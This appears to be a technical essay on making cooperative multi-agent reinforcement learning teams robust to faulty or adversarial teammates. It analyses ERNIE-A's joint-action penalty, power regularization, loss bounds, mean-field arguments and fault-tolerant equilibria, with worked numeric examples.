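$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q(s,a;\omega) - \sum_{n=1}^{N} Q_n(o_n,a_n)\Big)^2\right]$$

This is the form that Bukharin and colleagues give. Zhang, Yang and Zha weight the lights in the sum by how well connected their junctions are. In the plain version, training changes light $n$'s value in proportion to

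$$\frac{1}{N}\,\delta_n + \lambda_Q\Big(Q(s,a;\omega) - \sum_{m=1}^{N} Q_m(o_m,a_m)\Big)$$

where $\delta_n$ is the error in the light's prediction of its own reward and $\lambda_Q$ is the weight of the linking loss. The critic enters only through the second term. Suppose the individual values add up to the true values of joint actions A and B from the earlier example, 10 and 9.8. ERNIE-A has lowered the critic's estimates to 9.68 and 9.78, so the bracket is −0.32 for A and −0.02 for B. Training pushes down the values of the individual actions that make up A more strongly, and the lights may eventually choose B.

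This route weakens the penalty somewhat. Each light keeps learning from its own reward, which the penalty leaves unchanged. The linking loss works in both directions, so it also pulls the critic back towards the sum of the individual values. Zhang, Yang and Zha note that this loss need not reach zero. The bracket is the same for every light, so it lowers all their values without identifying the light on which the team depends.

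Smoothing the critic can also bring a light's two individual values closer together. The light behaves as before as long as the better action keeps the higher value, but a small error is more likely to reverse its choice.

### The traffic-light test

Bukharin and colleagues tested ERNIE-A in a traffic simulator on a two-by-two grid with a light at each of its four junctions. The road segments were 400 metres long, and 700 cars an hour entered through each incoming lane. Every second, each light either kept its phase or switched. Its reward was

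$$R_n = -0.5\,q_n - 0.5\,w_n - 0.5\,d_n - 0.25\,e_n - f_n + v_n$$

where $q_n$ is the total length of the queues at the junction, $w_n$ is waiting time, $d_n$ is delay, $e_n$ is the number of emergency stops and $v_n$ is the number of vehicles that got through. The term $f_n$ is 1 if the light switched and 0 otherwise, so an unwanted switch costs a point even before it affects the queues.

The lights trained without disturbances for five episodes of 3,000 steps. In the test, an adversary changed the action of one randomly selected light 3 or 5 per cent of the time. Each test lasted 5,000 steps, and the first 1,000 were used to fill the roads with cars. In the remaining 4,000 steps, the adversary would change about 120 or 200 of the 16,000 individual actions.

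The experiment compared ERNIE-A with unmodified QCOMBO and with a version of QCOMBO trained to tolerate random noise in its observations. Over five runs of each method, both baselines did poorly when the adversary interfered, while ERNIE-A kept a higher reward. Bukharin and colleagues present the results as curves, so it is hard to say exactly how large the advantage was. They conclude that $K = 1$ is enough to make a team more robust.

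The result supports using the penalty against rare, brief interference by one agent at a time. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that is hostile for a whole episode, because here a light could start correcting an unwanted switch one second later. It does not show that $K = 1$ would protect a team against several simultaneous failures. The other methods were also fairly weak baselines, since neither had been trained to handle altered actions.

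It is also unclear whether ERNIE-A worked by reducing over-reliance. All four lights had the same number of neighbours and the same traffic, so the team had little reason to depend on any one light. The reward curves don't measure influence, so finding out whether any light's influence fell would require measuring it with and without the penalty. ERNIE-A might have helped in another way, for example by preparing the critic for unusual joint actions.

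Zhang, Yang and Zha had already used a road network that would make a more revealing test. A main road with 700 vehicles an hour crosses a nearly empty side road and then a busy one. If the first light is controlled only for the traffic at its own junction, it keeps the main road green almost all the time and overloads the second junction. To help the team, it has to hold cars back. The two lights have the same abilities but different roles, so a test there could show whether the penalty removes unnecessary dependence without weakening the coordination the task requires.

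### The penalty on observations

ERNIE's main penalty is separate from ERNIE-A. The method searches for the small change in an agent's observation that most alters its policy's output, and penalises the size of that alteration. To make training more stable, Bukharin and colleagues treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses its move knowing how a follower will respond. The policy is the leader and the disturbance is the follower, so each policy update accounts for how the worst disturbance would change in response. ERNIE's theorems concern this kind of smoothness. Another version of ERNIE applies the idea to the average state of a large population.

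The penalty's effect depended on the base algorithm. When copies of the four trained lights controlled a six-by-six grid, the penalty raised QCOMBO's reward from −320.66 to −152.60. With COMA as the base algorithm, the reward fell from −330.55 to −337.25.

The instructions that Bukharin and colleagues published with their code show how to compute the observation penalty but not the joint-action penalty. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes ERNIE in terms of its observation penalty and uses the same code to test ERNIE. Results labelled "ERNIE" in later comparisons may therefore be weak evidence about ERNIE-A.

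### Penalising power through the reward

The closest relative of ERNIE-A appeared in the same year. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define an agent's *power* as the amount by which it could reduce a teammate's return by acting as harmfully as possible for one step. When all agents share one reward, the power of agent $j$ is

$$\text{power}_j(s) = V(s) - \min_{a'_j} Q\big(s,(a'_j,a_{-j})\big)$$

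where $V(s)$ is the return to expect if every agent follows its policy. This resembles single-agent influence but counts only losses. Each agent then maximises its usual reward minus $\lambda$ times its teammates' average power.

In one of their examples, two players earn 3 each if both choose action X, but a player who chooses X gets nothing if the other turns hostile, while action Y guarantees 2. The other player's power is 3 under X and 0 under Y, so X scores $3 - 3\lambda$ and Y scores 2. A player should therefore choose Y once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3.

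Li and Dennis put the penalty in the reward, whereas ERNIE-A puts it in the critic's loss. Putting it in the reward avoids distorting the critic's estimates. In the earlier example, a slip reduces the value of joint action A by 8 and that of B by 0.5. With a power penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$, A scores 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 and B scores 9.8 − 0.025 = 9.775, so the team prefers B. The critic can still correctly value a slip under A at 2.

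Li and Dennis also give the weight $\lambda$ a clearer meaning by relating their objective to a game in which $\lambda$ sets the probability that a teammate takes its most harmful action at one random step. They use this relation to prove that there is always a set of policies in which no agent can improve its combined score by changing only its own policy. They apply the penalty in every state, including states that arise only after a failure. Otherwise, agents that normally worked independently might start to depend heavily on one another once a teammate failed.

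Two training methods were tested in a version of Overcooked where one agent can fetch only onions, the other can fetch only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of one ingredient. Each agent has its own distant pot, and they share a closer one. The team makes the most soup, nine portions, if one agent uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot. But the agent using its private pot can then ruin its partner's soup by adding the wrong ingredient to the shared pot. If both use their private pots, they make eight portions and neither can spoil the other's soup.

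Of the two methods, PRIM subtracts the power penalty from the reward at every step, while SBPR occasionally makes a teammate act harmfully during training. In a second kitchen, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that deducts 100,000 points. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Kitchen | Training | Team reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
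| Ordinary | Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive | Reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM reduced the reward by 10 per cent and power by about 60 per cent. In the explosive kitchen, only PRIM kept the reward high and avoided the danger. Li and Dennis had set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 there, so SBPR produced too few harmful actions for the agents to learn from them reliably. PRIM evaluates a harmful action at every step and gives it a small weight, but this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action.

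These experiments provide more direct evidence than the traffic test because they measure power as well as reward, but they involve only two agents. For larger teams, Li and Dennis average power over teammates, which can hide one dominant agent among many weak ones. ERNIE-A avoids this problem by using a maximum instead of an average.

### Later variants

No later work seems to have built directly on the joint-action penalty, though some uses related measures. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also has a penalty that reflects how much altered actions could harm a team, but uses it to find agents to attack, not to train a more robust team.

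*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) divides a team into two groups and measures how much one group's actions reveal about the other's actions and next observations. It then trains the team under attacks that weaken this connection. Its measure is closer to the "coreset" premise than ERNIE-A's own penalty is, because it concerns how agents affect one another's behaviour, not only how they affect the team value.

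The penalty weight $\lambda$ does not have to be constant. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study penalties that protect against altered inputs. They treat robustness as a constraint that training has to meet, and adjust the penalty's weight as the policy trains. A similar rule for ERNIE-A could set a limit on single-agent influence, raise $\lambda$ while the team exceeds it and lower $\lambda$ afterwards. Bukharin and colleagues suggest making $\lambda$ depend on the current state. This could let light 4 keep a large influence at rush hour, if the traffic requires it, and discourage the same influence at three in the morning.

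## What smoothness guarantees and where it fails

The traffic test gave ERNIE-A some support, but a test covers only the attacks it tried. A theorem could rule out large losses under every attack of a given size. Bukharin and colleagues prove several theorems to motivate ERNIE, but the theorems all concern smoothness in the state, whereas ERNIE-A smooths the team value in the joint action.

### What ERNIE's theorems prove

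The theorems assume rewards between −1 and 1. An environment is *smooth* if nearby states have similar rewards and lead to similar next states when the agents take the same joint action:

$$|r(s,a) - r(s',a)| \le L_r \lVert s-s'\rVert, \qquad \lVert P(\cdot|s,a) - P(\cdot|s',a)\rVert_1 \le L_P \lVert s-s'\rVert$$

$P(\cdot|s,a)$ lists the probabilities of the possible next states. The second condition adds up the absolute changes in these probabilities, so moving 5 percentage points of probability from one next state to another counts as 0.1. A policy is smooth, with constant $L_\pi$, if its action probabilities change between any two states by at most $L_\pi$ times the distance between those states.

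In a smooth environment, the team value is also smooth in the state, whatever policy the agents follow:

$$|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)| \le L_Q \lVert s-s'\rVert, \qquad L_Q = L_r + \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}$$

If $L_r$ and $L_P$ are both 0.1, then $L_Q$ is 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. $L_Q$ grows with $\gamma$ because a small difference in where the team goes next can affect its reward for a long time.

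By another theorem, a smooth environment always has a nearly optimal smooth policy. For any tolerance $\tau$, some policy comes within $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible return and has a smoothness constant of at most $|A| \log|A|\, L_Q/\tau$, where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. The policy is a *softmax*, which gives each joint action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta Q}$. Actions with higher $Q$ values are more likely, and a small change in the values causes only a small change in the probabilities.

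The published proof incorrectly puts the total probability of poor actions below $\tau$. With two actions whose values differ by exactly $\tau$, the softmax with $\eta = \log|A|/\tau$ picks the worse one a third of the time. The theorem still holds because this softmax loses at most $\tau$ of value per decision on average. The factor $|A|$ in the constant is also unnecessary. If every value changes by at most $d$, the softmax probabilities change by at most $\eta d$ in total, so the constant can be $\log|A|\, L_Q/\tau$. For 25 traffic lights with two phases each, this reduces the multiplier on $L_Q/\tau$ from about 580 million to about 17.

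Bukharin and colleagues apply these results to teams by treating the team as one decision-maker that knows the full state and picks a joint action. Agents that act separately can't always follow the resulting policy. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. A sharp softmax over joint actions puts almost half its probability on each matching pair, but two agents that each pick a side at random match only half the time. They can agree to go left, but the theorem doesn't show that separate agents always have a smooth policy that is nearly as good.

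The theorem that bears most directly on robustness concerns noisy observations. If the noise never moves the observed state by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)| \le \frac{2L_\pi\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the return from state $s$ with correct observations and $V^{\tilde\pi}$ is the return with noisy ones. The environment doesn't have to be smooth. At each step, the noise changes the action probabilities by at most $L_\pi\varepsilon$. These changes also alter where the team goes, so after $t$ steps the probabilities of its possible states have shifted by up to $tL_\pi\varepsilon$. Adding up the discounted effects gives the square in the denominator.

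With $L_\pi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the largest possible return is 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 20, and the largest possible return is 100. Once $L_\pi\varepsilon$ reaches $1-\gamma$, the bound is as large as the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so it no longer excludes any possible loss. In a team, the joint policy's constant can be as large as the sum of the agents' own constants, which makes the guarantee weaker for larger teams.

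Another theorem shows that a wide enough neural network can closely approximate a smooth function without being much less smooth itself. Bukharin and colleagues note that the function's input could include the action as well as the state. But the theorem assumes that the function is already smooth, so it is no reason to expect a team value to be smooth in the joint action.

A team can meet all of these conditions and still depend entirely on one agent. Suppose the reward is 1 when agent 1 presses a button and 0 otherwise, regardless of the state. Then $L_r$ and $L_P$ are both zero, and the environment is perfectly smooth. A policy that always presses the button is also smooth, and observation noise doesn't affect it. But if agent 1 breaks down and stops pressing the button, the team earns nothing.

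### A bound for misbehaving agents

ERNIE-A needs a guarantee about joint actions, which Bukharin and colleagues do not provide. The bound derived here is not from their paper, though both of its steps are standard. It assumes that changing one agent's action never moves the true value of the team's policy by more than $L$:

$$\left|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)\right| \le L \quad \text{for every } s,\, a,\, i \text{ and } a_i'$$

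In other words, no agent's single-agent influence exceeds $L$ in any state or at any joint action. If $m$ agents change their actions, we can make the changes one at a time. Let $a^{(k)}$ be the joint action after $k$ changes. Then

$$\left|Q^\pi(s,a^{(0)}) - Q^\pi(s,a^{(m)})\right| \le \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left|Q^\pi(s,a^{(k-1)}) - Q^\pi(s,a^{(k)})\right| \le mL$$

The condition must hold at every joint action, including those in which some agents have already failed. Suppose two robots back each other up, so that the team loses nothing if only one fails and 1 if both fail. At the usual joint action, each robot has an influence of 0. After one has failed, the other has an influence of 1, so $L$ is 1.

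The other step turns the loss from one decision into the loss over a whole run. It uses the *performance difference lemma*, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford's work of 2002. If $\tilde\pi$ is the policy of the compromised team, the lemma can be written as

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\tilde\pi}}\left[\sum_a \big(\tilde\pi(a|s) - \pi(a|s)\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\right]$$

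Here $d^{\tilde\pi}$ describes how often the compromised team visits each state, with later visits counting for less. At each step, the bracket compares the compromised team's action with what the trained team would have done, assuming every agent follows the trained policy from the next step on. The discounted sum of these differences exactly equals the total change in return. If the agents' policies use memory, the state must include that memory.

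Suppose that up to $m$ agents deviate a fraction $p$ of the time and the team otherwise acts normally. The average loss per step is at most $pmL$, so

$$J(\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le \frac{pmL}{1-\gamma}$$

With $L = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 1$ and $p = 0.05$, the team loses at most 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1. The bound rises to 2 if the agent misbehaves all the time.

These limits are exact, for example, when each of fifty agents adds 0.02 to the reward at every step it works. The team's normal return is 100. One agent that idles 5 per cent of the time lowers the return by 0.1, and one that never works lowers it by 2.

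The fraction $p$ must be discounted the same way as the rewards. The first 50 steps of a 1,000-step run are only 5 per cent of the steps, but they carry about 40 per cent of the total weight. If an agent deviates during those steps, the limit is therefore 0.79 instead of 0.1.

This bound isn't much stronger than the observation theorem's, even though it has $1-\gamma$ in its denominator instead of $(1-\gamma)^2$, because $L$ limits changes in $Q$, which already includes later rewards. Suppose one agent's action changes the immediate reward by at most 0.02 and the next-state probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. Its effect on $Q$ could still be as large as 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 1.01. With that value of $L$, the bound for an agent that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time is about 5. A low $L$ therefore requires that no agent can greatly reduce the team's long-term reward with a single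 action.

### The same condition in safe multi-agent learning

Zhu and colleagues rely on a very similar condition in their analysis of attacks that raise a team's safety cost. They assume that changing one agent's action moves the expected safety cost $Q_c$ by at most $B(s)$, and that

$$B(s) \le c_{\text{ind}}\left(p_{\text{unsafe}}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{unsafe}}(s)$ is the highest probability, under any joint action, that the next state is unsafe. If entering an unsafe state costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, the bracket is the highest total cost that could follow. The number $c_{\text{ind}}$ is then roughly the share of that maximum that one agent controls. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bracket lies between 99 and 100, so even a share of 1 per cent allows an influence of about 1. The immediate danger in $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ makes almost no difference.

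Zhu and colleagues also change the agents' actions one at a time to get a limit of $mB(s)$. Unlike $L$, their limit can vary with the state. But they assume it holds for the deployed team, and their analysis does not show how to train a team that satisfies it.

Their limit on the added cost grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, $m$, so they suggest that compromising more agents could do more harm than strengthening the attack on each. The square appears because, if an attack changes each agent's action with probability at most $q$, they limit the probability that anything changes to $mq$, then assume that all $m$ actions may change whenever one does. Counting the expected number of changes gives a tighter limit. On average, at most $mq$ actions change, and each moves the cost by at most $B(s)$, so one decision adds at most $mqB(s)$ to the cost on average.

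For example, suppose the attack changes each of three agents' actions with probability 0.1, and $B(s)$ is 1. Zhu and colleagues' method gives a limit of 2 × 0.3 × 3 = 1.8, while counting the changes gives 0.3. Their condition therefore implies that the harm from one decision grows at most in proportion to the number of compromised agents. This holds even when agents back each other up, because $B(s)$ already has to cover cases where other agents have failed.

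They also consider attacks that stop after $K$ steps, for which the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes $(1-\gamma^K)/(1-\gamma)$. The same change works for the team's reward. If one agent with an influence of at most 0.02 jams and someone repairs it after ten steps, the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 0.19, even if the team needs much longer to recover, because $Q$ already includes the reward lost during recovery.

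### Estimated and real dependence

The bound applies to the true team value, but ERNIE-A penalises a critic's estimate of it. If the critic's error is never more than $e$, a measured influence of $\hat L$ guarantees only that

$$L \le \hat L + 2e$$

because the estimates for both joint actions may be wrong, in opposite directions. With $\hat L = 0.02$ and $e = 0.5$, the true influence could be as high as 1.02. The guaranteed limit for one agent that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time then rises from 0.1 to 5.1.

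Errors of this kind are likely because the penalty pulls the estimates for rare failures towards those for normal play, as it did for the slip under joint action A. A critic can therefore look smooth while the team still depends just as much on one agent, and that dependence falls only if the agents change what they do.

The critic also has to be accurate in unfamiliar states. The lemma averages over the states that the compromised team visits, and after a failure the trained team may never have encountered these. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for fixed-length tasks that can average over the states the trained team visits instead, but it then needs the values of the compromised team's policy. Either the states or the values have to come from the compromised team, so data from normal play alone can't confirm the bound.

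Even in familiar states, ERNIE-A penalizes high influence but does not cap it. Because it trades smoothness against accuracy on average, a few joint actions can keep a high influence if smoothing them would reduce accuracy too much. With $K = 1$, it also fails to detect agents that back each other up, unless the training data include cases where one of them has already stopped.

To use the bound, a tester would have to estimate $L$ separately by running the simulator from a range of states and joint actions, including those that follow a failure. Even then, the largest influence found would be only a lower limit on $L$.

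### A weaker signal for each agent

A smooth team value also makes it harder for each agent to learn what to do. COMA, one of the algorithms that Bukharin and colleagues combined with ERNIE, trains each agent on its *advantage*, which compares the action it took with its average alternative:

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|o_i)\,Q\big(s,(a_i',a_{-i})\big)$$

where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation. If changing one action moves $Q$ by at most $L$, the advantage can't exceed $L$ in either direction. The agent then has to learn from differences of at most 0.02, for instance, while the returns it observes may vary by much more because of what its teammates do.

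Suppose the returns after either of two actions have a standard deviation of 1. To measure a difference of 0.2 with a standard error half that size, an agent needs about 200 tries of each action, and to measure a difference of 0.02 equally well, it needs about 20,000. Some training programs rescale the advantages to a standard size, but this enlarges the critic's errors by the same factor.

If the true team value is flat, each agent's mistakes reduce the reward only slightly. With fifty agents that each add 0.02 to the reward, one that never learns its job lowers the team's return by 2 per cent. But all fifty receive the same weak signal, and if none of them learns, the team earns nothing. A team that spreads its reward evenly over many agents can therefore be robust once trained but slow to train. If the critic is flat only because of the penalty, each mistake lowers the return more than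 the critic predicts. This could produce more lazy agents, since an agent has little incentive to work if the critic gives nearly the same value when it idles.

### When every agent must act

Some tasks rule out smoothness. Suppose four agents have to lift a beam together, and the team earns 1 if all four lift and 0 otherwise. If one agent stops, the reward falls from 1 to 0 under any policy. If a critic's estimates for these two joint actions can differ by at most 0.2, its errors must add up to at least 0.8, because the true values differ by 1. At least one of the two estimates is therefore wrong by 0.4 or more.

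In practice, how the error divides depends on the mix of joint actions in the training data. Early on, each agent might lift half the time. Attempts with exactly one agent idle are then four times as common as full lifts, and the estimates with the smallest squared error are 0.36 for a full lift and 0.16 with one agent idle. If the team must first choose between this task and another that pays a guaranteed 0.5, it will choose the other one. It then gets little practice at lifting and may never find out that a full lift is worth 1.

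After the agents have learned to lift 95 per cent of the time, the critic's best estimates are about 0.85 for a full lift and 0.65 with one agent idle. Its estimate for success is now fairly accurate, but it greatly underestimates the damage from a failure. Anyone using it to find agents that the team depends on would measure an influence of 0.2 for each agent instead of 1.

The penalty is also zero when all four agents stand idle, because a single agent that starts to lift changes nothing. An idle team is perfectly smooth when smoothness is measured at the joint actions the team takes. Low influence in normal play therefore does not indicate a good team unless the reward is also high.

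The bound still holds for the beam, with $L = 1$. If the team lifts a new beam at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its return is 100. One agent that fails 5 per cent of the time lowers that return by exactly 5.

### Two replies from Bukharin and colleagues

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that not all environments are smooth, but argue that many are smooth almost everywhere, so a preference for smooth policies should do little harm. Their example is Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft. The reward changes smoothly during the flight and jumps only when the craft lands or crashes.

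That is reasonable as a guide to training, since most of the flight can benefit from a smooth policy despite the jump at the end. But every flight ends in a state with a jump, so the proportion of such states is a poor measure of how much they matter. The reply is weaker still for joint actions. If twenty agents have to lift the beam together, the jump directly affects the estimates for only 21 of more than a million joint actions: the full lift and the twenty in which one agent is idle. The team value is flat almost everywhere, but those 21 include the only joint action that earns anything. Adjusting the penalty to the state, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest for future work, would help only if the training program could identify where the task requires a jump.

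They also reply that a non-smooth policy may be optimal under normal conditions but is usually not robust. A smooth policy may do somewhat worse in normal operation but better when something goes wrong. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this trade-off in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained single agents to control simulated walking and running robots, then attacked the agents' observations in six ways. "Worst-case training" maximises the return under the most harmful disturbance. The smoothness penalty is close to ERNIE's penalty on observations. Each cell gives the normal return, followed by the return under the most damaging attack.

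| Robot | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 |

Worst-case training reduced normal returns by 32 to 72 per cent. The smoothness penalty reduced them by at most about 5 per cent, raised them on two robots, and did better than worst-case training under attack on three of the four. So the reply is sound for noisy observations, where robustness can be achieved while reducing normal returns very little.

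The result may not carry over to malicious or faulty teammates. The theory behind these experiments covers only disturbances that leave the best action unchanged. Under such disturbances, a policy can in principle be both optimal and robust, and Li, Lv and colleagues attribute the losses under worst-case training to the difficulty of finding such a policy. When a teammate fails, the best action for the others often changes, and the highest reward they can earn may fall.

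With bad teammates, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often they fail. In the earlier example, joint action B, which loses little after a slip, is better on average than A only if slips happen more than about 2.7 per cent of the time. The penalty contains no estimate of how often agents will fail after deployment, so the developer has to account for this when choosing $\lambda$. With the beam, the team has no equivalent of B to switch to, so smoothing makes the critic less accurate without making the team more robust.

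## Why one agent should matter little in a large uniform team

The premise behind ERNIE-A, that a homogeneous team should have no "coreset agents", draws on research into very large teams, which replaces the full list of what every agent is doing with a summary of the population called the *mean field*. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for cooperative teams of interchangeable agents. Each agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action, the share of agents in each state, and the share taking each action, but not on which agents make up those shares. The team maximises the average of its members' returns.

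The summary mainly saves computation. The amount of data needed for ordinary Q-learning over joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, while the amount needed for Gu and colleagues' method does not depend on that number. In a simulated network-congestion task, their method beat existing multi-agent algorithms once there were more than 50 agents. The summary also matters for robustness, because one agent in a team of $N$ makes up only $1/N$ of the population.

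### Ten agents and a thousand

When one agent switches actions, the share of agents taking the old action falls by $1/N$ and the share taking the new one rises by $1/N$, a total change of $2/N$. Suppose the team value never changes by more than $C$ times the total change in the shares. Then single-agent influence has a limit that shrinks as the team grows:

$$I_i \le \frac{2C}{N}$$

For example, if the team value is 100 times the share of agents that work, then $C$ is 50. One agent that stops working lowers the value by 10 in a team of 10, but by only 0.1 in a team of 1,000. With this limit on influence, the general bound for misbehaving agents depends only on their share of the team, so 100 bad agents in 1,000 can do as much harm as one in 10.

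A threshold removes this protection. If the value is 100 when at least 60 per cent of the agents work and 0 otherwise, and exactly 60 per cent are working, one more failure lowers the value from 100 to 0, whether the team has 10 members or 1,000. A steep slope is nearly as bad in a small team. If the value rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the working share goes from 59 to 61 per cent, one failure can lower it by as much as 50 in a team of 10 and as much as 5 in a team of 1,000. A team can protect itself by staying well above the threshold. With a threshold of 60 per cent and 700 of 1,000 agents working, 100 can fail without changing the value.

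Even when the immediate reward is smooth, a small change can grow over time. Yang (2026), in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony*, studies teams in which some agents may be idle at any step, and describes the population by the agents' states, since an idle agent has a state but no action. One of the guarantees requires a factor $\alpha$ to be below 1. When every agent acts,

$$\alpha = \rho_P + L_P$$

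where $\rho_P$ is the largest share of a difference between two agents' situations that can survive one step, and $L_P$ measures how strongly an agent's next state depends on the rest of the population. If the agents' rules of action stay fixed, a shift in the population is at most $\alpha$ times as large one step later.

With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted shifts, including the first, add up to at most 9.2 times the first. With $\alpha = 1.1$, a shift caused by one agent in 1,000 could in principle spread to the entire population within 73 steps. A traffic jam that starts when one car brakes is an example of such growth. Agents that copy the crowd make such growth more likely, because a shift in the crowd also changes what they do.

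Gu and colleagues prove that the mean-field model approximates a real team with an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, which comes from chance. If each of 1,000 agents works with probability one half, the number working typically varies by about 16 from one moment to the next, so a single failure is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Because of this error, a mean-field model can describe the team well and still be too coarse to measure one agent's influence. For 1,000 agents, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.03, while one agent's share of the team, $1/N$, is 0.001.

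### ERNIE for large teams

Bukharin and colleagues adapted ERNIE to mean-field learning, in which $Q$ takes the distribution of the agents' states, $d$, as an input. The penalty measures how much the action values could change if this distribution were slightly different:

$$R(s) = \max_{W(d',d) \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{a} \big(Q(s,d',a) - Q(s,d,a)\big)^2$$

$W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, measured as the share of agents moved times the distance they move. A limit of 0.01 allows the search to move 10 of 1,000 agents by one unit each, all 1,000 by a hundredth of a unit, or a single agent by ten units. Like the Euclidean limit for continuous actions, it doesn't restrict how many agents change. Because the limit is hard to enforce exactly, Bukharin and colleagues subtract a multiple of $W$ inside the maximum. The search can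 then make a large shift if the resulting change in $Q$ outweighs the subtracted amount.

This version protects against wrong information about the population's states. Bukharin and colleagues apply the formula only to states, but it could also perturb the average action of an agent's neighbours, which would be closer to the problem of malicious teammates.

The tests used teams of 3 to 30 agents in cooperative navigation, a task in which agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks. As the noise in the observations increased, ERNIE's reward stayed higher and fell more slowly than that of ordinary mean-field training. No agent behaved maliciously, so the tests provide little evidence about how much a team depends on individual members. The teams were also small for a mean-field argument, since each agent in a team of three is a third of the population.

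### Irrational players in large games

Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, give a more general game-theoretic result about large groups. They study what happens to a *Nash equilibrium* when some players behave irrationally. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It tolerates $t$ faults if, whatever any $t$ players do, each other player's strategy still earns within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff that player could get.

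Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, illustrate this with a game in which 1,001 players decide whether to stay at home in a pandemic. Staying at home yields a payoff of 0.4, and going out yields $1-p$, where $p$ is the share of the other players who are out. In one equilibrium, everyone goes out with probability 0.6, and both options yield 0.4 on average. If 50 players go out regardless, the expected value of $p$ rises to 0.62 and the expected payoff from going out falls to 0.38. A player who keeps to the original strategy then averages 0.388, only 0.012 less than by staying at home. In a game with 11 players, a single irrational player can raise this loss to 0.024.

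Gradwohl and Reingold prove separate results for two kinds of game:

- **Continuous payoffs.** If one player's action can change another's payoff only slightly, every equilibrium tolerates a number of irrational players proportional to $n$, the total number of players. In the pandemic game, one player can change another's payoff by at most $1/(n-1)$.
- **Anonymous players.** If a player's payoff depends on how many others take each action but not on who they are, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number of order $\sqrt{n}$. This holds even if the payoffs have thresholds.

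Chance helps explain how a game with thresholds can tolerate any faults. When 1,000 players choose at random, the number choosing an action already varies by about 16, so two or three irrational players barely change the odds of crossing a threshold. Anonymity also means that it doesn't matter which players an attacker targets. As *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) points out, in a more general game the effect of a given number of deviating players may depend on which ones they are.

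These theorems show that the healthy players have little reason to change their strategies, but a cooperative team needs a guarantee that they still do well. Suppose each player earns 0 if somebody else pulls a lever and 1 otherwise. The game is anonymous, and since no player's own action affects its own payoff, every strategy is optimal whatever the others do. The equilibrium in which nobody pulls the lever therefore tolerates any number of faults, yet one irrational player can reduce everyone else's payoff to zero. Continuous payoffs do limit the loss, because $t$ irrational players can lower a payoff by at most $t$ times as much as one can.

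### Yes-or-no decisions

If the outcome is a number, a team can divide influence equally, giving each agent $1/N$. A group that has to decide between yes and no can't make every member's influence that small. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions* (Kahn, Kalai and Linial, 1988) defines a voter's influence as the probability that its vote decides the result when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. Single-agent influence instead takes the worst case, which is 1 for every voter in a majority vote because the others might be evenly split.

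With 101 voters, the other 100 split evenly about 8 per cent of the time, so each voter has an influence of 0.08. Other voting rules can reduce this, but only to a point. Kahn and colleagues prove that under any rule that gives yes and no equal chances, some voter has an influence of at least

$$c\,\frac{\log n}{n}$$

where $c$ is a fixed positive number. A simpler argument had already shown that the average influence is at least $1/n$. One voter who decides alone brings the average down to exactly $1/n$, but that voter has an influence of 1.

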